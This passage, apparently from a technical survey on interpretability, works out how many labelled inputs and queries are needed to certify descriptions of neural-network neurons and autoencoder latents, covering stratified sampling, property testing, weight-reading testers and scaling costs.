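Oikarinen and colleagues tried two kinds of prior. A uniform prior gives every image the same 1% probability of showing the concept. This is simple but ignores that the sampling rule chose many of the images because they probably show the concept. The other prior uses SigLIP's estimate for each image, limited to between 0.1% and 99.9%. It gave the lowest error in their tests and accounts for the roughly fivefold saving.

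The exact value of the uniform prior had little effect on the error. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest this is because changing the value mostly scales all the labels together, which leaves a correlation unchanged. This reasoning doesn't extend to recall and precision. For example, doubling every label would double the estimated precision.

Switching from the uniform prior to SigLIP's changed the results much more. For one of the two image classifiers, the same ratings gave the best method of writing descriptions an average correlation of 0.151 with the uniform prior and 0.238 with SigLIP's. That method also uses SigLIP to find its descriptions, so a prior from SigLIP could favour it. This probably didn't decide the ranking, because the method came first with both priors and the other four methods' scores rose too. But if SigLIP misclassifies draughts as chess, the error can affect the choice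 of description, the choice of images and the final labels.

A checker who wants a certificate about the concept itself should therefore use a prior that doesn't come from the model that proposed the description, and have careful raters label a random subset to measure the remaining error. Even then, the certificate holds only if the raters' mistakes meet the formula's assumptions.

### Stratified sampling

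In stratified sampling, the checker divides the inputs into groups called strata, labels a random sample from each and combines the results according to the size of the groups. If stratum k contains a share W_k of all inputs and the estimate within it has variance V_k, the combined estimate has variance

V = Σ W_k² · V_k,

as *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources (2016)* shows for the accuracy of a classifier. Labels do most good in strata that are large or mixed. If nearly all the passages in a stratum have the same label, a small sample is enough to estimate their share with little absolute error.

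*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act (2023)* proposes stratified sampling for online platforms that must report how much rule-breaking content their filters miss. A classifier sorts the comments into bins by how likely they are to break the rules, and people label a random sample from each bin. An inaccurate or unfair classifier makes the sampling less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, because a person makes the final decision on every sampled comment.

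Stratifying passages by whether the chess neuron fires, the obvious choice, hardly helps in estimating recall. By the normal approximation, estimating recall to within ±5 points takes about 137,000 labels when they are split optimally between the two strata, and about 138,000 with plain random sampling. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the cases the neuron misses, which are still scattered among the passages on which it doesn't fire.

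A search for chess terms would divide the silent passages more usefully. Suppose it flags 0.5% of all passages, all of them silent, and these include every missed case. Labeling a few thousand of the flagged passages would give a good estimate of how many cases the neuron misses. But to show that the search hasn't overlooked enough cases to bring the recall below 85%, the checker would still have to label about 48,000 of the other silent passages and find no chess in any of them. The search therefore cuts the number of labels needed by a factor of about three or four. Even a perfect search wouldn't remove the need for those 48,000 labels, unless the checker assumes that it found every missed case.

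The best way to divide labels between strata depends on how mixed each stratum is, which the checker can only learn by labelling. If they use too few labels to learn this, they may put the rest in the wrong strata, but if they use too many, their sample will be almost the same as one drawn at random. *Near Optimal Stratified Sampling (2019)* studies this trade-off.

Stratified sampling allows the strictest guarantee of the methods that choose inputs, because the draws within each stratum are random. The checker can calculate an exact interval for each stratum, divide δ between the strata and add up the limits. Existing tests of descriptions often have strata but too few labels in the stratum that matters most. EleutherAI's detection test uses activating examples from every tenth of the activation distribution and 20 random non-activating examples. For the chess neuron, 20 silent passages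 would have about a 0.2% chance of including a missed case.

### Generated inputs

A checker who can't find enough chess passages can have a language model write 738 of them and measure the neuron's recall on those to within 5 points. But the result holds only for passages that this model writes in response to this prompt, so no number of them can guarantee anything about the recall on D. A model asked for text about chess will probably write about openings and grandmasters, and rarely about a chessboard in the corner of a hotel lobby.

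*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity (2025)* tests latents on generated text without using descriptions of them. A language model sees passages that activate a latent and writes similar ones, and the researchers count how often the latent fires on the new text. They leave out the description because, when a test starts from one, low recall can mean either that the description is wrong or that the latent fails to fire on inputs that belong to its concept.

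This is a useful warning sign for a checker, because if a latent doesn't fire on text that people can't tell apart from its activating examples, any short description of it will have low recall on such text. A good result is weaker evidence, because the new passages imitate ones on which the latent already fires and so are unlikely to include kinds of chess text on which it never does.

### Searching for counterexamples

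A checker can also write inputs meant to prove the description wrong. The LessWrong post *automating interpretability with agents* requires a correct description to survive this "break testing" and to account for most of a latent's activations.

A checker who searches for a chess passage on which the neuron is silent may find one within minutes, which would refute the claim that the neuron fires on all text about chess. Random sampling would need about 28,500 labelled passages on which the neuron is silent. But failing to find a counterexample by searching has no statistical meaning, because nobody knows how likely the search was to find one. The same is true when developers search for prompts that make a model produce a rare harmful output.

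A counterexample is most useful when it points to a group of inputs that the checker can easily pick out. Suppose the search finds that the neuron does not fire on games written in notation, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3". The checker can find these passages in the corpus with a text search and make them a separate stratum in the audit set. By labelling a few hundred random passages from that stratum and taking its size into account, the checker can estimate how many chess passages the neuron misses there. The resulting upper limit on the neuron's recall is a guarantee about D, even though a deliberate search suggested the stratum.

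## Testing a structural property with few queries

Every description so far has been about which inputs make a component fire. A claim can also be about only the form of a component's function, for example that a neuron depends on at most five words, without naming them, or that its output is a linear function of its inputs. Such a claim is worth checking before searching for a description, because a phrase about a few words can't fit a neuron that depends on hundreds.

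As in PAC verification, checking can take far fewer inputs than learning. Computer scientists have studied this as property testing since the 1990s. Much of this reduction depends on the checker choosing the inputs and on the component having the property exactly.

### What a tester guarantees

Suppose each input consists of n yes-or-no features, such as whether each of n words appears in a passage. (In this section, n is the number of features in one input, not the number of inputs tested.) A property is a set of functions, such as all functions that depend on at most five features. The distance from the component's firing function f to the property is

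dist(f) = the smallest P(f(x) ≠ g(x)) over all functions g that have the property.

The function f is ε-far from the property if this distance is at least ε. A tester is an algorithm that observes f on a limited number of inputs, called queries. Under the usual definition, given by Blais in *Testing Juntas*, the tester must accept with probability at least 2/3 if f has the property and reject with probability at least 2/3 if f is ε-far from it. If f lacks the property but is closer than ε, the tester may give either answer.

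Repeating the test makes a wrong answer less likely. A tester has one-sided error if it never rejects a function that has the property. Running such a tester three times, and accepting only if all three runs accept, cuts the chance of accepting an ε-far function from 1/3 to 1/27.

Components that rarely fire are a problem here, as they were for accuracy. The chess neuron fires on only 5% of passages, so it matches a neuron that never fires on the other 95%. A neuron that never fires is linear and depends on no features, so a tester with any ε above 0.05 may accept the chess neuron whatever its structure. ε therefore has to be well below the firing rate.

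### The linearity test

A function of yes-or-no inputs is linear, and is called a parity, if it outputs whether the number of "yes" values in some fixed set of features is odd. A neuron that tracks whether the text is inside a quotation could work like this. Its inputs would be whether a quotation mark appears at each of n possible places in a passage, and the text is inside a quotation after an odd number of marks.

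Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld found a test that needs only three queries per trial. The checker draws two random inputs x and y and forms x ⊕ y, which has a mark wherever exactly one of the two has one. They then check whether

f(x ⊕ y) = f(x) ⊕ f(y),

where ⊕ on the right is 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1. A parity always passes. A function that is ε-far from every parity fails each trial with probability at least ε.

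To see why, write F(x) = −1 when the neuron fires and F(x) = 1 when it is silent, and write each parity the same way. For a set S of features, let r_S be the average of F(x) times the parity of S. This equals 1 minus twice the distance between f and that parity, so the largest r_S is 1 − 2·dist(f). The squares of all the r_S add up to 1. A trial passes exactly when F(x)·F(y)·F(x ⊕ y) = 1, and the average of this product is the sum of the cubes of the r_S. Therefore

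average = Σ r_S³ ≤ (largest r_S) · Σ r_S² = 1 − 2·dist(f).

The probability of passing is (1 + average)/2, which is at most 1 − dist(f).

The number of trials is then the same as in the zero-failure test. For a 1% tolerance at 95% confidence, the checker needs 299 trials, or 897 queries, whether the passage has 200 possible places for a quotation mark or a million.

Learning which parity f is takes at least n queries, because there are 2^n parities and each answer is a single bit. If f is exactly linear, n queries are also enough, because the checker can test one feature at a time. The checker can then audit the result on 299 random inputs, for a total of n + 299 queries. Below 598 features, this method uses fewer queries than the linearity test and also gives a full description of f.

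The test still works fairly well when f is almost a parity. If f differs from the nearest parity on a share p of inputs, a trial fails with probability at most 3p, because each of its three queries hits an exception with probability p. The failure rate therefore lies between p and 3p, so the checker can use it to estimate p to within a factor of three. Requiring no failures would be too strict, because a neuron with exceptions on 0.1% of inputs could fail at least one of the 299 trials up to 59% of the time.

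In interpretability research, "linear" instead usually means that the output is a weighted sum of real numbers. Such sums still satisfy f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), but the guarantee above doesn't carry over directly. Adding two typical activation vectors can also give a vector that the network never produces.

### Dependence on at most k features

A function that depends on at most k of its n features is called a k-junta. *Testing Juntas Nearly Optimally* (Blais, 2009) gives a test that looks for k + 1 features that affect the function's output.

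In each round, the checker draws two random inputs, x and y, and builds a hybrid that keeps x's values on the features already known to matter and takes y's values on all the others. If the neuron responds differently to x and the hybrid, at least one of the other features must matter, and a binary search finds one. The checker switches half of the differing features, uses the neuron's response to pick a half that contains a feature that matters, and repeats this on that half until one feature is left. With 100,000 features, the search takes at most 17 queries. The checker rejects the claim after finding more than k features that matter.

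A true k-junta never has k + 1 such features, so the error is one-sided. If the neuron is ε-far from every k-junta, then holding any k or fewer features fixed and redrawing the rest changes its response with probability at least ε. Each round therefore finds a new feature with probability at least ε.

For k = 5, ε = 0.1 and 100,000 words, the binomial distribution gives a 95% chance of finding six features that matter in an ε-far neuron within 103 rounds. This takes 206 queries for the comparisons and up to 102 for the searches, or about 310 in all.

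Blais proves a looser guarantee for these values, about 2,060 queries for a confidence of 2/3. To make the number independent of n, the algorithm first divides the features at random into 10²⁰·k⁹/ε⁵ groups and searches for groups instead of single features. Here that would be about 2 × 10³¹ groups, far more than there are features, so a real checker may as well search the features themselves. The total number of queries then grows with log n, but a million features would need only three more queries per search than 100,000.

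Learning the function also requires finding out how the neuron responds to each of the 2^k combinations of the k features. This adds 32 queries for five features and about a million for 20, while the same test needs fewer than 1,000 queries for 20 features. Property testing therefore saves few queries when a neuron depends on a handful of words, but many when it depends on dozens.

A checker without a particular k in mind can run the test with k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until it accepts. This estimates how many features the neuron depends on, to within about a factor of two.

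The same idea applies to a single input. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *The Query Complexity of Certification*, look for k features whose values guarantee the response to a given input, whatever the other features are. If adding a feature can never switch the neuron off, they can find such a set in about k⁸·log n queries, while functions in general require at least 2^k. Ignoring constants, however, the method for general functions takes 2^k·k·log n queries, which is fewer than k⁸·log n until k reaches about 37.

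### Components that nearly have the property

Real components rarely follow a rule exactly. Suppose a neuron follows a rule about five words on 99.5% of inputs, with scattered exceptions. Redrawing the other words then changes its response about 1% of the time. In the remaining hundred or so rounds of the junta test, the checker will probably find a sixth word that matters and reject the nearly true claim that the neuron depends on only five.

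A tolerant tester must accept functions within ε₁ of the property and reject those that are ε₂-far, where ε₁ is less than ε₂. For k-juntas, this can take many more queries than non-tolerant testing. *Mildly Exponential Lower Bounds on Tolerant Testers for Monotonicity, Unateness, and Juntas* (2023) proves that distinguishing a distance of 0.1 from one of 0.2 takes at least 2^(c√k) queries, for some constant c > 0, if the tester must fix all its queries in advance.

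Less is known about checkers who can choose each query after seeing the previous answers. Chen and Patel (2023), in *New Lower Bounds for Adaptive Tolerant Junta Testing*, proved that the number of queries these checkers need grows faster than every power of k when the two thresholds are close enough together. Tal and Yuan (2026), in *Quantum Advantage in Tolerant Junta Testing*, report that the best known method takes roughly 2^(k^(1/3)) queries, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. Even for thresholds as far apart as 0.01 and 0.49, they knew of no method that needs substantially fewer queries and no proof that the number must grow faster than every power of k.

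For small k, though, the union bound gives a practical number of inputs. There are about 8 × 10²² ways to choose five words from 100,000, and 2³² possible rules for each choice. Estimating the error of every rule to within ±5 percentage points takes about 15,700 random inputs at 95% confidence, and these estimates also give the distance to the nearest 5-junta. That is about 50 times as many inputs as the strict test needs, but they can be ordinary passages. Finding the best rule among so many could still take more computation than is feasible. With 20 words, the test needs about 145 million inputs.

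Checking a named set of words takes far fewer queries. The checker draws pairs of passages that agree on the five words and records the share q of pairs in which the neuron fires on one passage but not the other. Among passages with a given combination of the five words, let p be the share on which the neuron fires. The best rule based on those words is wrong on a share of these passages equal to the smaller of p and 1 − p. The neuron's response differs between two such passages with probability 2p(1 − p), which is between one and two times as large. Averaged over all combinations, the best rule's error is therefore between q/2 and q.

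By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 pairs are enough to estimate q to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, regardless of vocabulary size. Tolerance requires many queries only when the checker must also rule out every other set of words.

### Choosing from natural inputs

The junta test mixes features from two inputs, which can produce strange hybrids. If the features are words, a hybrid is a jumble of words from two passages. Blais's theorem allows each word to appear at its natural frequency, but it requires the words to appear independently of each other. Words in real text are not independent; for example, "bishop" is much more common near "rook".

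In *Active Property Testing*, Balcan, Blais and colleagues (2011) object to invented inputs because often nobody can label them. A doctor can test an existing patient for diabetes, but can't say whether the patient would still have it if their age were different. In early experiments on handwritten digits, algorithms that invented their own images got poor results for this reason.

A network gives an activation for any input, even nonsense, but its behaviour on jumbled text may have little to do with its behaviour on D. A neuron might depend on five words in every real passage and on hundreds in jumbled ones. The junta test would then reject the claim that the neuron depends on only a few words, even though that claim is true wherever people use the model.

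In active testing, the checker first draws a large pool of unlabelled inputs from D and can then query only those inputs. Distance is also measured over D. The table shows how the number of queries grows for a fixed ε, ignoring constants. The results for threshold functions assume normally distributed inputs.

| Property | Any input allowed | Only inputs from the pool | Learning the function |
|---|---|---|---|
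| Fires in at most d intervals | Constant | Constant | d |
| Weighted sum of n numbers exceeds a cutoff | Constant | Between n^(1/3) and √n | n |
| Copies a single feature out of n | Constant | log n | log n |
| Depends on at most k features out of n | k log k | At least k log n | k log n + 2^k |

Testing for intervals is the clearest success. Suppose a neuron takes years as input, and someone claims that it fires on at most d separate periods. Learning where the periods begin and end takes a number of labels proportional to d, but Balcan and colleagues can test the claim with only about 1/ε⁴ labels, whatever d is.

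The method compares the function's values at pairs of nearby years. A function with d intervals has at most 2d boundaries, so two nearby years rarely fall on opposite sides of one. For larger d, the checker picks closer pairs to keep the expected share that disagree at around ε². For a function that is ε-far from having d intervals, this share is larger by a factor of roughly 1 + ε. Detecting such a small difference takes about 1/ε⁴ pairs. Only the pool has to grow with d, so that it contains close enough pairs.

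At ε = 0.1, testing takes about 1/ε⁴ = 10,000 labels, ignoring constants. Learning takes about d/ε, so testing takes fewer labels only when d is above about a thousand. If a neuron is thought to fire on three historical periods, d is far below that, and finding the periods takes fewer labels than testing.

Blum and Hu (2017) also point out, in *Active Tolerant Testing*, that the method is guaranteed to accept a function only if it is within about ε³ of having d intervals, or 0.1% when ε = 0.1. Their method estimates the distance to within ε using about (1/ε⁶)·log(1/ε) labels, which is still independent of d. At ε = 0.1, this is over two million labels before constant factors.

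For single features, the pool removes the whole advantage of testing over learning. A draft survey, also titled *Testing Juntas*, describes a test that needs only a constant number of queries if the checker can choose any input. The checker first runs the linearity test, which leaves only parities and functions close to them. The checker then draws 64 random pairs of inputs and, for each pair, tests whether the response to an input containing only their shared features is 1 exactly when the responses to both inputs are 1. A function that copies one feature always passes, but a parity of several features often fails.

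With a pool, the checker can't construct such triples. Suppose there are a million features, each present in a random half of the passages, and the checker has observed the neuron on 15 passages. Those 15 passages allow 32,768 possible firing patterns, so about 30 features will match any given pattern by luck, and even a neuron that fired at random would seem to copy a feature. Lucky matches start to disappear only after about 20 passages. After 30, if the claim is true, there is usually only one feature left, so the checker has also learned which feature it is. Balcan and colleagues prove that no active tester can avoid this log n growth, but it does little harm in practice because 30 passages are very few.

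Saving queries matters less for components than for patients, because observing activations takes little compute. Active testing is more useful when answers are harder to get, for example when each one requires a separate intervention or when an outside auditor pays for each query to a company's model.

Distribution-free testing is another way to deal with natural data. The checker draws inputs from an unknown distribution D and measures distance over D, but can also query inputs it constructs. For juntas, this requires few extra queries if the checker can choose each query after seeing the earlier answers. According to *Classes Testable with O(1/ε) Queries for ε Below an n-Independent Threshold* (2026), about (k log k)/ε queries are then enough, ignoring logarithmic factors in 1/ε. If the checker must fix all its queries in advance, it needs a number at least exponential in k.

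### Reading weights instead of running inputs

All these testers treat the component as a black box. Czumaj and Sohler (2025), in *Property Testing of Computational Networks*, instead let the tester read the network's weights, and count each weight as one query. Their basic network has n yes-or-no inputs, one hidden layer of m neurons and one output:

f(x) = 1 if Σ_j w_j · max(0, Σ_i a_ij·x_i) > 0, and f(x) = 0 otherwise.

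All weights lie between −1 and 1. The main property studied is that the output is 0 on every input, which means the component never fires.

Deciding this exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently for every network. Czumaj and Sohler prove this with a network of only three hidden neurons. Given a list of whole numbers, they set the weights so that each input selects some of the numbers, and the network outputs 1 only if those numbers add up to exactly half the total. Deciding whether the network ever outputs 1 then means deciding whether the list can be split into two parts with equal sums, which is a well-known NP-hard problem.

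They therefore settle for an approximate answer with two tolerances, ε and δ. A network is (ε, δ)-close to never firing if changing at most a share ε of the weights in each layer could make it fire on at most a share δ of all possible inputs. Otherwise it is (ε, δ)-far. The tester must accept networks that never fire and reject those that are (ε, δ)-far, each with probability at least 1 − λ, where λ is the largest allowed probability of error.

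The tester picks s input nodes and t hidden neurons at random and reads the weights that connect them to each other and to the output. It scales up the sampled network's output to the size of the full one and subtracts a safety margin of εnm/16. It then tries all 2^s settings of the sampled inputs and rejects if the result is positive for any of them.

The proof that the test rejects networks that are far from never firing has two steps. The first shows that such a network has at least one input on which the weighted sum at the output exceeds εnm/8. Suppose there were no such input. We could then choose a share ε of the hidden neurons, all with positive output weights, and set their output weights to −1 and their input weights to 1. On nearly every input at least a quarter of the features are present, so this change would lower the sum by at least εnm/8 and stop the network from firing. (If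 too few neurons have positive output weights, setting those weights to zero is enough.) The network would therefore be close to never firing, which contradicts the assumption that it is far.

The second step uses Hoeffding's inequality to show that the sampled network reproduces this large sum to within εnm/16. Even after subtracting this error, the sum is above the safety margin, so the tester rejects.

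A network that never fires must pass on all 2^s settings at once. Each setting corresponds to an input of the full network with every other feature absent, and the full network is silent on it. The union bound over 2^s settings requires t to be about s/ε². Since s is about 1/ε², t is about 1/ε⁴, and the number of weights read is

s·t = O(ln²(1/(ελ))/ε⁶).

This formula contains neither n nor m, so the number of queries does not depend on the size of the network. It also does not depend on δ, as long as δ is at least e^(−n/16). The same method works for the OR function, which fires on every input with at least one feature present.

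To read so few weights, the tester has to be allowed mistakes in both directions, because a tester that never rejects a silent network must read at least on the order of m weights. If it has read fewer than m/4, some choice of the remaining weights always makes the network silent, so it can't safely reject. Czumaj and Sohler give a one-sided tester that nearly achieves this minimum. It reads all the hidden-layer weights of a few random input nodes and rejects only when it has found an input on which the network fires.

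The result also depends on measuring δ over all possible inputs with equal weight. In a distribution-free version, where inputs come from an unknown distribution D and the tester can look at individual bits of samples from D, the tester needs at least on the order of n^(1−1/k) queries for every constant k. This bound gets close to n as k grows.

The simplest case, k = 2, gives √n. Czumaj and Sohler secretly divide the input nodes into pairs, and D switches on exactly one pair at a time. In one kind of network, both members of a pair have identical weights to the hidden neurons that promote firing, so the network fires on D. In the other kind, those weights are independent and the network is silent. The tester cannot tell the two kinds apart until it happens to examine both members of a pair, which takes about √n tries. With larger groups in place of pairs, it must examine every member of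 a group.

### When random inputs miss everything

Czumaj and Sohler also describe a network that is hard to test with random inputs because they rarely make it fire. One block of input nodes promotes firing, and a second block, twice as large, suppresses it. The network fires only if more than twice as many nodes are on in the first block as in the second. A random input usually switches on about half of each block, so the second block has about twice as many nodes on as the first. The network fires on at most a fraction e^(−10√ε·n/8) of inputs.

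With ε = 0.00001 and n = 100,000, this share is below 10^(−171). Random sampling would in practice never find such an input, yet for small enough δ the network is (ε, δ)-far from never firing, and the weight-reading tester rejects it.

Random sampling still gives the right answer for the certificates discussed so far, because the description "never fires" is wrong on a share of inputs far below any tolerance a user would set. The example matters only to someone who wants a claim about every input or expects an adversary to choose the inputs. Such an adversary would find a firing input at once by switching on only the first block.

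The tester is also impractical for networks of realistic size. The construction needs ε below 2^(−16), which makes 1/ε⁶ at least about 8 × 10²⁸. The example with 100,000 inputs has about ten billion weights, so reading every weight would take far less work.

Less extreme values don't help much. At ε = 0.1, 1/ε⁶ is only a million, but the constants are so large that with λ = 0.05 the published algorithm would read about 3 × 10²² weights. Czumaj and Sohler say that they didn't optimise the constants, but even the smallest samples that satisfy the conditions in their proof come to about 10¹⁸ weights, a million times as many as a trillion-parameter model has. Trying all settings of the millions of sampled inputs would also be impossible.

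The number of weights increases further with more hidden layers. For a fixed number ℓ of hidden layers, it grows as 1/ε^(8ℓ), ignoring logarithmic factors. With two hidden layers and ε = 0.1, this is 10¹⁶, ignoring constant factors, and the theorem applies only if each layer has well over 200 million neurons.

The definition of distance also counts very different networks as close. Czumaj and Sohler prove that every large enough network with one hidden layer is close either to never firing or to the OR function. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, about 2,120 inputs and ten hidden neurons are enough. Changing a tenth of such a network's weights could make it almost constant, however well it detects chess. A tester for any property that both functions have, such as "adding a feature never stops the network from firing", can therefore accept every network of this size without reading anything.

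Czumaj and Sohler found some less trivial properties that can be tested. These are properties that a function keeps when some of its outputs change from 0 to 1, such as "fires on at least these inputs". The number of queries needed grows with the logarithm of the number of minimal functions that have the property. But it also grows as 1/δ, and the inputs are still yes-or-no.

How to test the claims an interpretability researcher would most like to check by reading weights is still an open problem in this model. Czumaj and Sohler's list of unsolved problems includes testing for dependence on one feature or on k features, tolerant testing, and real-valued inputs. They note that testing for a single feature is a different problem from testing for silence, though the two look almost the same.

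## How the number grows with the size of the network

Certifying one fixed description to a 1% tolerance at 95% confidence takes 299 inputs, and the description must be correct on all of them, regardless of the network's size. But most people want to know about more than one component, and a larger network has more components to certify and more weights to determine. The autoencoders that researchers train on larger networks also tend to have more latents, many of them for rarer concepts.

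### Certifying many components at once

Suppose a checker has a final description for each of N components and wants at least a 95% chance that no bad description gets a certificate. The union bound works here as it did for candidate descriptions. If each component's test has a failure probability of δ/N, the probability that any bad description passes is at most δ. The zero-failure test then needs

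n ≥ ln(N/δ) / (−ln(1 − ε)).

| Components | No mistakes, every error below 1% | Every error known to ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 738 |
| 307,200 (the neurons of GPT-2 XL) | 1,556 | 3,265 |
| 1 million | 1,673 | 3,501 |
| 1 trillion | 3,048 | 6,264 |

Checking ten times as many components adds only about 229 inputs to the zero-failure test. The same inputs can be used for every component, because the union bound holds even when the components' mistakes are related.

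However, the longer test rejects more good descriptions. A description with a true error rate of 0.1% passes the 299-input test 74% of the time, but passes the 1,673-input test only 19% of the time. A better test uses about 2,900 inputs and allows up to five mistakes. It gives the same guarantee for a million components, and a description with an error rate of 0.1% passes it 93% of the time.

Many users could also accept a few wrong certificates. If each of a million tests has a one in 10,000 chance of passing a bad description, at most 100 bad descriptions pass on average, and each test needs only 917 inputs. If 50,000 descriptions pass in total, 100 bad ones make up about 0.2% of the certificates.

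A claim about the average component takes far fewer inputs to check. If a checker draws 299 random pairs, each with a new component and a new input, and finds no mistakes, that is enough to show that a million descriptions are wrong on less than 1% of inputs on average. This gives no guarantee about any particular component, such as the chess neuron.

### The cost of labels

All million components can share the same 1,673 forward passes. Labels are harder to share, because a judgement of whether a passage is about chess can't be reused to decide whether it is about earthquakes. If each component has a different concept, the checker needs 1.67 billion judgements. With one human rater per judgement, at 0.4 cents each, these would cost about $6.7 million.

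The table uses the prices that Paulo and colleagues published for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model. The last row is for the zero-failure test with a 1% tolerance and 95% confidence for all the latents together.

| Task | 1 million latents | 12 million latents |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the descriptions | $200 | $2,400 |
| Scoring each by detection on 100 passages | $5,880 | $71,000 |
| Certifying all of them | $98,000 | $1.35 million |

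Certifying a million descriptions would therefore cost about 500 times as much as writing them. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), detection and open models cut the cost of scoring about 150-fold compared with OpenAI's 2023 method.

Paulo and colleagues also tried a cheaper method called embedding scoring. A small model turns each passage and each description into a list of numbers, and the method uses the similarity between the two lists to predict whether the passage activates the latent. This costs about $50 per 100,000 latents. If every description were tested on the same passages, the model would process each passage only once, which would remove most of the cost of labelling. But the scores had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with human ratings, compared with 0.59 for detection and 0.69 for fuzzing, so these labels are too poor for a certificate.

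Another way to save money is to check only the most promising latents. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) did this for a model that predicts protein structure, keeping only latents that reappeared in independently trained autoencoders. The cost per interpretable latent fell from $1.69 to $0.33, not counting the cost of training the extra autoencoders. But the number of interpretable latents found also fell, from 17 to 9.

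### Identifying a whole network

An observer could try to determine everything the network computes instead of checking its components one by one. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many inputs this takes if the observer knows the network's shape but not its weights. Let q be the number of weights, including the constant (bias) that each neuron adds to its weighted sum.

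Their first theorem is about analytic networks, which use smooth functions such as tanh. An analytic function's values on any small region determine it everywhere. For almost any choice of 2q + 1 inputs, any two networks of the same shape that give the same outputs on those inputs give the same outputs on every input.

The number, 2q + 1, comes from counting dimensions. Two networks with q weights each have 2q weights in total. Each probing input adds one equation, which requires both networks to give the same output on it. This typically removes one dimension from the set of pairs that compute different functions but agree on every input so far. After 2q inputs, at most isolated pairs remain, and one more input rules those out.

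Far fewer inputs are enough if the observer can see the activations in every layer. Suppose the activation function never gives the same value for two different inputs, as is true of tanh. The observer can then undo it and recover each neuron's weighted sum:

tanh⁻¹(activation) = weights · previous layer's activations + bias.

Only the weights and the bias are unknown, so a neuron with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns. Each probing input gives one equation, so d + 1 probing inputs are typically enough. The same probing inputs work for every neuron, so the number needed for the whole network is one more than the width of the widest layer.

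Take a tanh network with 768 inputs, 3,072 hidden neurons and 768 outputs. It has

q = 3,072 × 769 + 768 × 3,073 = 4,722,432 weights.

The theorem for outputs alone needs 2q + 1 = 9,444,865 probing inputs, while 3,073 are enough with the hidden activations. The first number may be far higher than necessary for this network, because the proof combines the network's 768 outputs into a single equation. Sarangi and colleagues show that fewer inputs can fail, but their examples are networks with one input and one output.

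For attention layers with visible intermediate results, d(2h + 1) + 1 suitably chosen inputs are enough, where d is the width and h is the number of heads. With a width of 768 and 12 heads, this is 19,201 inputs. Single-token inputs are especially useful because the token can only attend to itself, so the attention weight is always 1 and the equations for the rest of the head are linear. The result does not cover a transformer's feed-forward and normalisation layers.

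All these theorems assume exact values. A computer rounds tanh of a large number to exactly 1, which makes the weighted sum impossible to recover. The results for hidden activations also hold only for almost all settings of the weights. A network with two identical hidden neurons is an exception, because its outputs are the same however the next layer divides its weight between them. "Almost any choice" refers to inputs made of arbitrary real numbers. Text comes from a finite vocabulary, so the theorems don't guarantee that any number of passages, however large, is enough.

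### Why ReLU networks are different

Many networks use the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which has a kink at zero and is not analytic. Sarangi and colleagues prove that no finite set of inputs can identify every ReLU network. Their proof uses a "hat" function that three hidden neurons can compute:

hat(x) = ReLU(x − c + w) − 2·ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − c − w).

This function rises to a height of w at x = c and is zero everywhere outside the interval from c − w to c + w. For any finite list of probing inputs, we can choose a c that isn't on the list and two different widths w, both smaller than the distance from c to the nearest input on the list. The two resulting functions are zero on every listed input but have different heights at c, so the observer can't tell them apart using those inputs.

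If the observer allows a small error, random inputs work again, because a hat that is narrow enough hardly ever matters. With probability at least 1 − δ, any ReLU network of the same shape that matches the target's activations in every layer on

n ≥ (6/ε)·(q·ln(24eℓ/ε) + ln(2/δ))

random inputs also matches them on all but a share ε of inputs. Here e is about 2.718 and ℓ is the number of hidden and output neurons. For a fixed ε, this grows roughly as q·ln q. With outputs alone, the number is also multiplied by roughly the number of layers.

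For a ReLU network with the same widths as the tanh example, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 48 billion inputs with the hidden activations and 103 billion without them. The numbers are so large because the guarantee covers every network of that shape at once, so the candidate set now contains every possible setting of 4.7 million weights. Comparing the target with one network chosen in advance would take only 299 inputs.

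Neurons that almost never fire take the most inputs to check. When a ReLU neuron fires, its activation equals its weighted sum, so each firing gives one equation for its weights. If a neuron has 768 input weights and fires on 5% of probing inputs, finding its weights would typically take about 15,400 probing inputs.

### Why knowing the weights doesn't certify a description

An interpretability researcher usually has the weights already, so identifying them adds nothing. To find out whether the neuron fires on chess, someone still has to decide which passages are about chess, and the 3,073 probing inputs in the tanh example have no such labels. Even with the weights and a precise rule for what counts as chess, checking a claim about every possible input can take too much computation, as the hardness result for reading weights showed.

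Conversely, a certificate doesn't require knowing the weights. A description can pass the 299-input test while leaving open almost everything else the network does.

Sarangi and colleagues' experiments also suggest that finding one property of a network can take far fewer inputs than identifying the network. They trained a model to predict the accuracy of small image classifiers from the classifiers' activations on probing inputs. On five benchmarks, the model's ranking of the classifiers correlated with the true ranking at 0.94 to 0.97. They tried between 16 and 256 probing inputs, and using more generally improved the predictions. But such predictions depend on the new classifier resembling those used in training, so they don't certify its accuracy.

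### Rarer concepts in larger dictionaries

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) found a simple relation between the size of a sparse autoencoder and the rarity of the concepts it represents. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model, then looked for latents dedicated to particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods.

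For each autoencoder, the researchers found how common a concept had to be to have a 50% chance of getting its own latent. This frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of latents that were ever active. The largest autoencoder had about 12 million active latents, so the threshold was roughly one occurrence in 12 million tokens. They concluded that representing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take an autoencoder with about a billion active latents.

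Zipf's law may explain this. It is a common pattern in which the nth most frequent item is about 1/n as frequent as the most frequent one. If an autoencoder learns latents for the most common concepts first, one with ten times as many latents reaches concepts ten times rarer.

This greatly increases the number of inputs needed to check recall. Measuring recall to within ±5 points takes 738 occurrences of the concept, or about 9 billion random tokens if the concept occurs once per 12 million tokens. Guaranteeing this precision for all 12 million latents at once takes about 4,000 occurrences of each concept, or 48 billion tokens. The correction for checking N components at once grows only with ln N, but the rarest concepts have a frequency of about 1/N, so the number of random tokens grows roughly as N·ln N.

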